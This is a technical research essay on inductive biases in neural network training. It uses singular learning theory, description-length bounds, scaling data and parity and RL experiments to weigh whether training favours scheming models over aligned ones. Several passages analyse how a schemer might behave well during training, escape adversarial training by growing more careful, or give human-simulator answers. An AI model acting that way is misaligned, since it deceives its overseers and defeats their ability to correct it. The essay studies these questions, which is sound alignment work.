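The choice of optimizer matters less for whether a network generalizes than for which of several good solutions training finds. Huang and colleagues trained one image classifier with 13 optimizers, two of which didn't follow the gradient, and every version generalized well. In Fan and colleagues' tests, sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss, found larger low-loss regions and improved accuracy slightly.

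Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive methods such as Adam do the reverse. These methods partly compensate for how strongly each weight affects the network's output, which could cancel some of the advantage that simple functions get from filling more of weight space. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments with clean data, the choice between plain SGD and AdamW determined whether a backdoor appeared. A prior that leaves out the optimizer can miss such a difference. This matters for alignment because the difference between a schemer and an aligned model is more like the presence of a backdoor than a few points of test accuracy.

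The study of initialization changed only the size of the initial weights, not the random draw or any earlier training, so it doesn't show whether a model forgets a rule or goal it learned in a previous stage. Fine-tuning usually uses a low learning rate and relatively few steps, which keeps all three of Das and colleagues' totals small. If their estimates carry over to language models, fine-tuning is the stage where an argument that ignores the training path is least reliable.

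## Singular learning theory as another measure of complexity

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, measures how precisely a network's weights must be set to fit the data. Like the volume hypothesis, it relates complexity to the share of weight space a solution fills, but it also includes theorems about how that share changes as the amount of data grows.

### Why counting weights misstates complexity

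Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by counting its adjustable parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing models, adds a penalty of (d/2) × ln n to the total loss, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of examples. For a network with a million weights and a million examples, the penalty is about 6.9 million nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or 6.9 nats per example. A penalty this large would rule out most large networks, yet large networks often predict well.

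The formula assumes that different parameter settings give different functions, and that the loss curves upward in every direction from the best setting. Statisticians call models that meet both conditions regular and other models singular. Neural networks are singular. For example, doubling all the weights into a ReLU neuron, including its bias, and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged.

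In the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet calls this rescaling a boring technicality on its own. The theory is interesting because some regions of weight space have more freedom than others. For example, the output of a ReLU network with one input is a line with kinks. If two neighbouring pieces lie on the same straight line, the kink between them disappears, and the weights that set its position can vary without changing the function. Functions with fewer kinks therefore leave more of the weights free.

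### The learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the share of weight space in which the loss is within ε of its minimum. Under the theory's assumptions, as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m-1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. Halving the tolerated error takes about λ more bits of precision.

With a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w is between -√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the loss is flatter near its minimum, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. With two weights x and y and a loss of x² + y², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1.

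A loss of x²y² is zero along both axes, so the region where the loss is below ε is a cross whose arms get thinner away from the centre. Inside the square from -1 to 1, its area is 4√ε × (1 + ½ log 1/ε), which gives a λ of 1/2 and a multiplicity of 2. This loss arises in a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, when the correct output is always 0.

| Loss | λ | Multiplicity | How much the region shrinks when ε falls from 10^(-4) to 10^(-8) |
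|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 100 times |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 10 times |
| x² + y² | 1 | 1 | 10,000 times |
| x²y² | 1/2 | 2 | 55 times |

A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, which reproduces the classical penalty. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that in a singular model λ is at most d/2 and often less. A "simpler" model is therefore one with a smaller λ rather than one with fewer weights.

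Different solutions in the same network can have different coefficients. The smallest one determines λ for the whole network, because that solution's region shrinks most slowly. If two solutions tie for the smallest, the one with the larger multiplicity dominates, according to *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026). Researchers usually study the local learning coefficient, which applies the same definition near one trained solution. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that this local coefficient stays the same under a smooth change of the weights' coordinates. Such a change can alter the weight norm.

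### How more data changes the preferred solution

Watanabe's free energy combines fit and complexity in one number. For a region of weight space whose best solution has an average loss of L and a learning coefficient of λ, it is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

leaving out a term for the multiplicity and terms that stay bounded as n grows. A Bayesian learner gives each region a posterior probability proportional to e^(-F), so the region with the lowest free energy wins.

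Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.30 nats per example and a λ of 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.29 and a λ of 100.

| Examples | F of the simple solution | F of the accurate solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,092 | 3,821 | simple |
| 100,000 | 30,115 | 30,151 | simple |
| 200,000 | 60,122 | 59,221 | accurate |

The switch comes at about 104,000 examples and is sharp, because a difference of 36 nats corresponds to odds of about 10^15 to 1. Marty and colleagues' compression theory predicts similar switches, but its extra description length is a fixed number of bits, whereas the penalty here grows with the logarithm of the number of examples.

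Trained networks sometimes develop in comparable steps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that learned to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese, which was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent's regret (how far its reward fell short of the best possible) went down in steps while its estimated learning coefficient went up. This resembles the trade-off in the formula, but the theorem is about a Bayesian learner receiving more data. Applying it to the steps of ordinary training remains a conjecture.

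### How this differs from a simplicity prior

When two solutions have the same loss, the nL terms cancel. According to *Patterning* (2026), the learning coefficient then determines which algorithm the posterior favours. The odds are roughly

n^(λ₂ - λ₁) to 1 in favour of solution 1.

Under a 2^(-K) prior, more data doesn't change the odds between two programs that fit equally well, but in singular learning theory it increasingly favors the solution with the lower learning coefficient, λ. If two solutions' coefficients differ by 1, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 after a thousand examples and a trillion to 1 after a trillion. This happens because more data requires more precise weights, and that precision takes more bits for the solution with the higher λ. At a trillion examples, each unit of λ adds about 40 bits.

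Differences in volume that don't depend on the tolerance have much less influence. In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a 2023 post, Murfet points out that the overall size of a region contributes only to the terms that stay bounded. Any advantage in λ, however small, therefore eventually outweighs a fixed advantage of 50 bits, but this can take a very large number of examples. A competing region whose λ is lower by 5 catches up after about 1,000 examples, while one whose λ is lower by 1 needs 2^50, or about 10^15.

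### Skalse's objections and the replies

In that post, the alignment researcher Joar Skalse argued that singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. Skalse's main example is a learner with 15 weights that fits polynomials up to x⁴. One weight sets the coefficient of x⁴, a product of two weights sets that of x³, and so on up to a product of five for the constant term. Given the single data point (1, 1), the functions x⁴ and 1 both fit perfectly. The constant is simpler, but more weights can vary freely around x⁴, so Skalse concluded that x⁴ has the lower λ and that the learner is biased toward it.

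Murfet wasn't sure which function has the lower λ, but a direct calculation gives both the same value. If the loss measures error over a range of inputs, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2, whether it is one weight or a product of several. Every target polynomial therefore has a λ of 5/2, and x⁴ is favored only by its higher multiplicity.

A smaller example supports Skalse's conclusion, though. The learner is f(x) = u³ + vx, with squared error averaged over inputs from -1 to 1. Near the function x, the loss is u⁶ + (v - 1)²/3, so λ is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. Near the constant function 1, λ is 1. The sloping line has a lower coefficient than the constant only because the designer wrote the constant term as u³.

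Murfet accepted that such learners exist. Kolmogorov complexity depends on a function and a universal machine, whereas λ measures how much information it takes to refine an almost correct setting of a particular model's weights. A good Bayesian learner in this sense can still have a poor prior for real problems. Murfet separated the question of how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do. He thought singular learning theory was close to answering the first but far from answering the second. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

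Skalse also claimed that the theory ignores how weights map to functions. Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam objected that λ depends on that map, the prior and the data distribution. λ also predicts generalization, because a Bayesian learner trained on n examples has an expected excess loss of about λ/n on new examples from the same distribution. With a λ of 100 and 10,000 training examples, that is 0.01 nats per example. Skalse and Foré are both right, since the theorem gives a prediction once λ is known, but someone still has to show that networks have a low λ on real problems.

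One commenter sketched such an argument. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data, and we train one with four. The spare neuron can duplicate another, with the two splitting the output in any proportion, or it can switch off, which leaves some of its weights free to vary. The best solutions therefore have a low λ. If the data came from a four-neuron network, there would be no spare neuron. Functions that smaller networks can compute should therefore be easier to learn. Skalse agreed that λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks, but thought that once we assume this, we no longer need the rest of the theory to explain generalization.

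#### The limit of infinite data

Skalse also objected that the theorems concern unlimited data, where classical learning theory already explains generalization. The puzzle is why networks generalize from limited data, where their inductive bias still matters. Murfet considered it an empirical question whether the formulas apply to real amounts of data, and reported that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well in a small model with relatively few examples. Whether the formulas apply to language models was still an open question.

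The limit matters most for the idea that learning settles where valleys of low loss cross. For a loss of x²y² and a tolerance of 10^(-8), about 55% of the low-loss area is in the central 1% of a square centred on the crossing. Skalse's counterexample, a loss equal to the smaller of |x| and |y|, is also zero along both axes, but the arms of the cross have constant width, so only about 10% of the low-loss area is in the centre. The theorems exclude this loss because it has sharp corners, but the losses of ReLU networks have sharp corners too.

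Critics often object that the theory describes Bayesian learners rather than gradient descent. Skalse rejected this objection, considering the two similar enough in practice, while Murfet thought the gap was probably larger. A commenter on *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* called them completely different learning algorithms.

### Estimates for language models

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model, so researchers estimate it. They start from the trained weights and take many small random steps. The steps favour lower loss, and a penalty keeps the weights near where they started. If the loss rises steeply in many directions, the average loss along the way is high, and so is the estimate.

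In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connected λ to description length. They proved that some code can send n examples using λ log n more length, plus smaller terms, than the best possible code. The code first describes a model, then uses it to encode the data. Models that fill more of weight space get shorter descriptions because the sender can specify their weights less precisely.

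They then tested whether language models with a higher estimated λ are harder to compress. They rounded the weights of Pythia models (14 million to 6.9 billion parameters) to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss rose by 0.5. Later training checkpoints needed more allowed values and had a higher estimated λ. The relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training, with an R² of at least 0.98. But the fits left out some checkpoints, and both quantities rise during training, so any other measure that rises steadily would also correlate with compressibility.

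The estimates were only in the hundreds. A λ of 300 and a trillion examples would give a leading term of about 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes, which is far too little to hold the facts that even a small language model stores. Either the estimates are much too low, or most of the information is in the terms that the formula leaves out. Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic for large networks. They found that the result depends on the sampling settings, and recommend comparing estimates only within one model and with the same settings.

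Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that standard sampling in Pythia-1B moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. Estimates from such samples describe a wide area around the model, not the solution it reached. When penalties were strong enough to keep the predictions intact, the samples reflected the penalty and contained almost no information about the loss.

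Ji and colleagues therefore confined their samples to a region where predictions barely changed. They studied the model's 144 components at 154 checkpoints while it predicted closing brackets. Within the region, ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate, and the higher-order effects that distinguish w⁴ from w² added well under 1%. The number of constrained directions should level off at the learning coefficient, λ, as the tolerance tightens, but it kept growing, so these measurements don't give a definite λ.

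The estimates still contained some information about what the model was doing. At the final checkpoint, a component's estimated λ had a rank correlation of 0.64 with how much removing it changed the predictions. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* suggests relying less on the limiting coefficient and reporting quantities such as free energy and heat capacity, which researchers can measure at a stated tolerance.

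### An error bound that allows the inputs to change

The usual theorems of singular learning theory assume that all inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. Arguments about schemers and human simulators concern inputs unlike those in training, so the theorems don't cover them. Lucius Bushnaq, who wrote the Goodfire post with the padding argument, derived a bound without this assumption by starting from Solomonoff induction. In his setup, a learner at each step sees an input, predicts a label of 0 or 1, and then learns the correct label.

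1. Treat all programs of a fixed length as equally likely. Solomonoff induction's guarantee still applies: the learner's total expected loss is at most the length of the program that generated the labels, plus whatever randomness the labels contain.
2. Stop every program that exceeds a limit on time or memory, which makes the learner computable. The program that generated the labels may no longer fit within the limits. But for any program that does fit, the learner's total loss is at most that program's own loss plus its length.
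3. Replace the programs with a network whose weights are equally likely to be anywhere in a box. For any weights w* and any tolerance ε, the total loss over N examples is at most

C(w*, ε) + Nε + the total loss of the network with weights w*.

Here C(w*, ε) is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the box's volume occupied by networks whose log-probabilities match those of w* to within ε bits on every possible input.

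The proof of the third step starts from the learner's probability for the whole sequence of labels, which is an average over the box. Dropping the terms for networks that don't match w* can only lower this average. Each matching network gives the sequence at least 2^(-Nε) times the probability that w* gives it. Taking the negative logarithm gives the bound.

For example, suppose C is 300 bits at a tolerance of 0.001 bits. Over 10,000 examples, the learner loses at most 310 bits more than w*. Over 100,000 examples, this bound rises to 400 bits, but a stricter tolerance may lower it. If C is 366 bits at a tolerance of 0.0001 bits, the bound for 100,000 examples is 376 bits.

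The bound holds even if a classifier sees only outdoor photographs for the first half of the sequence and only indoor ones afterwards, as long as w* does well on both. However, the learner in the proof keeps receiving correct labels after the change. The bound limits only its total loss, so, like the guarantee for Solomonoff induction, it allows a few mistakes at critical moments, such as on the first indoor photographs.

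The bound also uses a stricter notion of volume than the learning coefficient does. The bound's C(w*, ε) counts only networks that match w* on all inputs, while the learning coefficient's V(ε) counts every network whose average loss on the training distribution is close to the minimum. In the example f(x) = u³ + vx, suppose every training input and every correct output is 1. The sloping line and the constant function then both fit perfectly, and both have a λ of 1/2. Their coefficients differ only if the loss also covers other inputs. Two functions can therefore have the same learning coefficient on the training data but behave very differently on other inputs. Goodfire expects the description length over all inputs to be at least as large as the one for the training distribution, but how much larger is an open question.

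### Whether a network prior can stand in for a program prior

Similar proofs don't make the two priors similar. Bushnaq states two conjectures that together would nearly make them interchangeable.

- A learner that uses bounded programs does almost as well as one that uses a network, apart from a constant for describing the network's architecture.
- A learner that uses a network does almost as well as one that uses bounded programs, apart from a constant for building a bounded universal machine inside the network.

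If both were true, replacing programs with a network would be little more than changing the programming language. Bushnaq expects something like the first to hold but thinks the second is probably false for arbitrary architectures. The theory of random weights has the same asymmetry, since it gives an upper bound on a function's probability but no lower bound.

Bushnaq's attempt to prove the second conjecture for transformers that write out their reasoning failed because of the padding. In the Goodfire discussion, he describes storing each bit of a program in one ReLU neuron. A short program leaves some neurons unused, and a very negative bias can keep them switched off. The bias must then stay very negative, while the neurons' other weights can take almost any value that isn't large enough to overcome it. The padding argument carries over exactly only if every unused weight is completely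 free. Because of these constraints, the bound multiplies the program's length by a factor greater than 1.

Even a factor of 1.1 would leave an uncertainty of 100,000 bits for a program of a million bits. As with Musat's theorem, that is far too imprecise to detect a difference of 50 bits.

### Consequences for goals and reporters

If the second conjecture held for language models, and training resembled Bayesian learning, researchers could carry over conclusions that depend on very large differences in program length. For example, a network would be unlikely to memorize answers that a much shorter rule could generate. The limits on time and memory would also exclude the universe-simulating programs that the malign-prior argument needs. But a schemer's extra reasoning would incur no penalty as long as it fit within those limits, because the bound has no term for running time.

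Even if the factor were exactly 1, a smaller difference, such as the 50 bits Carlsmith estimates between two goals, would not establish which goal is simpler, because the choice of machine could change the difference by more than that.

Suppose that, among possible reporters, the direct translator has a description 1,000 bits longer than the human simulator's. The learner might then answer as the simulator does until its loss on correct labels for tampering cases added up to about 1,000 bits, which would take 100 labels at 10 bits each. After that, it would favor the translator. In the diamond problem, nobody can supply those labels, so the bound gives no reason to expect honest answers.

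The learning coefficient λ gives a new version of the counting argument about goals. Suppose an aligned model's goal depends on 50 weights, and training constrains all of them, which adds 25 to the model's λ. The content of a schemer's goal can vary without affecting the training loss, so the weights that encode it add nothing, but the schemer needs other weights to work out that it should behave well. If it needs 30 of these, they add 15. With a million examples and equal losses, the odds favour the schemer by 10^60 to 1. If it needs 70 instead of 30, the odds favour the aligned model by the same amount. These numbers are invented, and current estimates of λ are far too crude to replace them with real ones.

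The calculation also assumes that the losses are exactly equal. If scheming raised the average loss by only 0.001 nats, it would add 1,000 nats to the schemer's free energy over a million examples. A λ lower by 10 would subtract only 138 nats, so the aligned model would have much lower free energy. The loss term grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the λ term grows only with the logarithm of that number. With enough data, even a very slight effect of scheming on performance would therefore matter more than which model is simpler.

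## Infinite-data reasoning and training runs with limited compute

The idealization's third claim is that there is enough data and compute for the idealized posterior to describe an actual training run. Many arguments about schemers start from this assumption. In them, training is so thorough that every remaining candidate model behaves perfectly. These models all have the same loss, so only the prior can favour one over another.

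### The limit argument

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger calls this assumption the limit of adversarial training. If an agent learns to run right instead of fetching the coin, developers can move the coin. If they keep finding such failures and adding them to the training data, all the models left, including any schemers, will fully understand what the developers want.

To conclude that training then produces the simplest of these models, the argument needs four premises:

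1. The training situations are varied enough to expose every wrong rule that a model follows openly.
2. Aligned models and schemers do equally well in all of those situations.
3. Training can reach every model that does so. Hubinger suggests that weight space has so many dimensions that training can in effect access all the solutions with minimal loss.
4. Training chooses among them by a fixed prior, whatever route it took.

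Hubinger thought that adversarial training, in which developers stage fake opportunities to misbehave, would catch some early schemers. But he expected that retraining a model after catching it would make it more careful rather than less deceptive, because that is the smaller change. A model might also keep learning after deployment, so that training never ends. To handle this case, Hubinger counts as training everything that happens before the model can do catastrophic harm faster than feedback can correct it.

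Real training runs differ from this picture. Developers usually stop training while the loss is still falling. Language models are trained on much of their data only about once, and they have too few parameters to store everything that would improve their predictions. These differences make the second premise doubtful, because it requires the candidates' losses to be equal.

### A ledger in bits

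The more data there is, the closer two models' losses must be for an idealized inductor to favor the simpler one. Suppose model B takes 1,000 more bits to describe than model A, but its average loss is 0.001 bits lower per token (a word or part of a word). A starts 1,000 bits ahead, and B gains one bit per thousand tokens, so B catches up after a million tokens.

| Tokens seen | A's advantage from its shorter description | B's advantage from better predictions | Preferred |
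|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 bits | 100 bits | A |
| 1 million | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | neither |
| 1 billion | 1,000 bits | 1 million bits | B |
| 15 trillion | 1,000 bits | 15 billion bits | B |

The limit argument depends on the case in which the two models make identical predictions and A therefore remains 2^1,000 times as likely as B, no matter how much data arrives.

The last row is roughly the amount of data Meta used to train its Llama 3 models. With that much data, an advantage of only 7 × 10^(-11) bits per token would cancel a 1,000-bit difference in length. If scheming made a model's predictions worse by 10 bits on one token in a billion, it would affect 15,000 tokens and add 150,000 bits to the schemer's loss, far more than any plausible saving from a simpler goal. But a schemer's eventual misbehaviour adds nothing to its loss if it happens only in situations that training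 doesn't include.

Gradient descent can produce, by chance, differences in loss that an idealized inductor would treat as decisive. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of several sizes on different amounts of data. When they repeated runs of a 134-million-parameter model with different random seeds, the loss varied with a standard deviation of 0.0003 to 0.0014 nats per token. Over a billion tokens, roughly the smaller of the two data sets they used for this test, even 0.0003 nats per token adds up to over 400,000 bits.

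### Two ways simplicity could matter

A run is underfit if it ends before the network has learned all the patterns its data supports. Exact ties between candidate networks are then unlikely, because almost any two will have learned slightly different patterns.

Suppose a network has 1,000 spare parameters. One feature would use all of them and save 0.01 bits per token. Ten other features would use 100 parameters each and save 0.002 bits per token each. If each parameter takes one bit to describe, an idealized inductor would adopt the large feature after 100,000 tokens and each small one after 50,000, so after a million tokens it would have all eleven. The network only has room for the large feature or the ten small ones, which together save twice as much. Its best choice depends on how much each feature saves per parameter, whereas the inductor can adopt every feature that saves more bits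 than it takes to describe.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could affect what training selects. One is the "extra criteria" frame, in which training selects for simplicity in addition to reward. A schemer with a simpler goal then has an advantage over an aligned model that earns the same reward. Training might even select a simpler model that performs slightly worse, as scientists sometimes prefer a simpler theory that fits the data less well.

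In the "contributors to reward" frame, training selects only for reward. A simpler goal helps because it frees parameters that the model can use to get more reward. Carlsmith notes that this frame relies on reward, which training is known to select for, and that it allows simplicity and speed to be compared by their effects on reward.

The extra-criteria frame applies to runs in which many solutions reach the same loss. Most comparisons between gradient descent and random sampling meet this condition, because the networks fit small data sets perfectly. The frame also applies to training that continues long after a network fits its training data perfectly. In Carlsmith's example, a form of double descent, a network of fixed size reaches zero training error, still does badly on new data, and then improves with further training. One explanation is that the extra time lets the inductive biases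 take effect.

A run that stops while the loss is falling has no such period, so the contributors-to-reward frame fits it better. Hubinger's objection that the two frames are equivalent, given the right constants, still applies. But the constants differ between these cases, so a preference for simplicity measured on a small, perfectly fitted data set may be weak evidence about pretraining on trillions of tokens.

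### How far developers train current models

Developers with a fixed compute budget can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the split that gives the lowest loss, using a model called Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter. A developer who follows it deliberately stops training before the model has learned all it could, because a larger model would make better use of the additional compute.

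Most developers now go well past this ratio. Huang and colleagues checked 257 base models, meaning models before fine-tuning. The median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were counted separately and had a median of 1,640 tokens per active parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that among models with downloadable weights, the ratio grew 3.1-fold per year from 2022 to 2025. The main reason is that a smaller model is cheaper to run once people are using it, as *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) explains.

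Most of this data is new to the model. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of models up to mid-2025, lists nearly all of them as trained on a single pass through their data. Huang and colleagues describe several passes over the best sources as common practice, but their models' predictions on new text kept improving even through four passes over a small data set. These runs are quite different from the experiments in which a network fits every training example and then keeps training.

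Using more data per parameter makes data less scarce but parameters scarcer, so it doesn't necessarily bring real runs closer to the limit argument. Huang and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss with one term for parameter count and another for the amount of data. The table applies it to a standard transformer with 100 million parameters.

| Tokens per parameter | Fall in loss from twice the parameters | Fall in loss from twice the data |
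|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08 nats | 0.08 nats |
| 100 | 0.10 nats | 0.04 nats |
| 1,040 | 0.12 nats | 0.02 nats |

Doubling the parameters helps about as much as doubling the data at Chinchilla's ratio, but about seven times as much at the ratio now typical of smaller models. The last row extrapolates beyond the 400 distinct tokens per parameter that Huang and colleagues tested. They also couldn't determine the lowest achievable loss from their fit, so it doesn't show how far current models are from the limit.

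The formula also gives the effect on loss of the 50 parameters that Carlsmith estimated a schemer might save. In the table's last row, 50 spare parameters would lower the loss by about 9 × 10^(-8) nats per token, or about 13,000 bits over the 104 billion training tokens. An idealized inductor that could use the spare parameters would therefore save far more than 50 bits. In an actual run, the effect per token would be thousands of times smaller than the variation between random seeds.

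The same penalty applies to anything extra that a schemer needs. If its additional reasoning used 0.1% of this model's parameters, the penalty would be 2,000 times the benefit of the simpler goal. When parameters are scarce, the comparison therefore depends much more on how many extra parameters scheming requires than on how long the goal's description is.

### Parity

Limited compute can also keep training from finding a simple rule at all. The standard example is parity. In Paren's version, the answer depends on whether a hidden half of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. With 18 bits there are 48,620 ways to choose nine of them, so 16 bits are enough to specify which nine matter. If the rest of the program takes 200 bits, an idealized inductor loses at most 216 bits before it learns the rule. If the labels contain no errors, an ordinary computer could also find the relevant bits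 quickly by solving simultaneous equations.

Gradient descent has a harder time because finding most of the relevant bits doesn't lower the loss. A network that takes the parity of eight of the nine relevant bits is right only half the time, the same as guessing. Paren cites proofs that any method learning only from averages over the data needs exponentially many queries for the hardest parities. In experiments by Barak and colleagues, which Paren also cites, networks succeeded abruptly after a number of steps that grew roughly as n^(O(k)), where k is the number of relevant bits out of n. Before that, they had been making gradual progress that didn't appear in the loss curve.

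In Paren's October 2026 experiments, training a transformer on more data for the same number of steps could make it do worse. Accuracy on the training data shows why. The table gives the results for an 18-bit parity after 10,000 steps.

| Distinct training examples | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
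| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| Unlimited (new examples at every step) | 50.0% | 50.0% |

With 2,400 examples, the transformer mostly memorized the answers. With 80,000, it could not fit its training data in the time available. The last row comes closest to the infinite-data limit, and there the transformer learned nothing, even though it had enough information. At 256 examples per step, it saw about 2.6 million examples, roughly ten times the number of possible 18-bit inputs.

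Plain feedforward networks, by contrast, reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000, in the same number of steps. Transformers did better when Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data. The longest parity they could learn then rose from 14 bits with 2,400 examples to 20 bits with 240,000. But on a 22-bit parity, a transformer with 240,000 examples reached only 77.1% accuracy on its training data, compared with 90.4% for one with 24,000 examples and a tenth as many steps.

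The order of the data mattered too. Transformers learned more efficiently when they spent the first 90% of training on a tenth of the examples before seeing the rest, whereas an idealized inductor would reach the same conclusion in either order.

Paren's results also partly support the idealization. On a 16-bit parity, both kinds of network learned the rule from 8,000 of the 65,536 possible inputs and got the rest right. Countless other functions fit those 8,000 examples, so the networks had a strong bias toward the short rule once training could reach it. A simplicity prior can therefore be good at predicting which of the reachable solutions a network will learn, even if it doesn't reliably predict which solutions training can reach.

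For arguments about goals and honesty, it therefore matters whether partial versions of a solution lower the loss. Scheming requires a long-term goal, an understanding of training, and the inference that behaving well now serves the goal. If these lower the loss only in combination, a schemer could have a very short description and still be hard for gradient descent to find. Hubinger's account avoids this difficulty because a capable model acquires the understanding and planning for other reasons, so the only remaining step is to make its goal long-term. The direct translator may face the same difficulty, since a reporter that can decode only part of the predictor's internal code may be no better than one that can decode none of it.

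### Pretraining as the prior for later training

Developers usually continue with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining. These stages begin with a model that already favours some behaviours over others, so a simplicity prior over programs or randomly initialized networks is no longer the natural starting point.

For one common form of RL, the pretrained model is literally the prior. The objective rewards good answers and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

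(probability under the original model) × e^(reward/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. The original model acts as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose the original model gives one answer a probability of 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. If both earn the same reward, the first remains 1,000 times as likely after training. The second becomes equally likely only if its reward is higher by about 6.9β. As in the limit argument, the prior determines which of two equally good candidates is more likely, but here the prior depends on what the model learned in pretraining. An answer with a long description can have a high prior probability if it is common in the pretraining text.

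In practice, the explicit penalty may not be essential. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes experiments by Gao and colleagues in which such penalties brought little benefit over stopping once the model had moved a certain distance. But at the same distance, penalized models earned more of the reward they trained on, so they must have learned somewhat different policies.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that RL stays close to the original model even without a penalty for moving away from it. In the paper's simplest experiment, a network labeled images of digits, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. For a picture of a 4, any even digit was acceptable, so many different policies had perfect scores. RL settled on policies close to the network's original one. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed answers, could move the network much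 further, depending on which acceptable labels the researchers chose.

The distance also predicted how much the network forgot about a second task, recognizing clothing. A curve based on KL divergence alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and for 71% in similar experiments on language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose supervised labels that kept the network as close as possible to its starting point, it forgot even less than it did with RL. They argue that RL stays close to the starting point because it trains on the model's own outputs, so it can only strengthen things the model already does at least occasionally.

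These results don't directly show whether RL favours schemers, because the formula compares answers, and a schemer and an aligned model can give the same answers during training. The same study provides some indirect evidence, since its language models and robot-control model lost little of their ability on unrelated tasks after RL. If a pretrained model doesn't scheme, a modest amount of RL may leave that unchanged too, though scores on standard benchmarks are weak evidence about goals. Hubinger guessed in 2022 that pretraining alone would not produce schemers, because predicting text is such a simple objective, but thought that fine-tuning a model to maximize human approval might.

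How much the starting model constrains the result depends on how far training moves it. In the experiments of *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), later training moved models by about 0.02 to 0.30 nats per token. That is a small change for any one token, but over a 1,000-token answer it adds up to 20 to 300 nats. A typical answer from the original model becomes about 500 million times less likely at 20 nats, and about 10^130 times less likely at 300. The starting model can therefore strongly influence each token without determining what long answers look like.

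The original model limits RL more when the desired behaviour is one it almost never produces. If it follows some strategy once in 10^12 attempts, a billion attempts have only a 0.1% chance of including that strategy, and RL can't reward what the model never tries. The chance may rise as training changes the model, particularly if partial versions of the strategy earn some reward. Otherwise RL will almost certainly not find the strategy, however short the program for it is.
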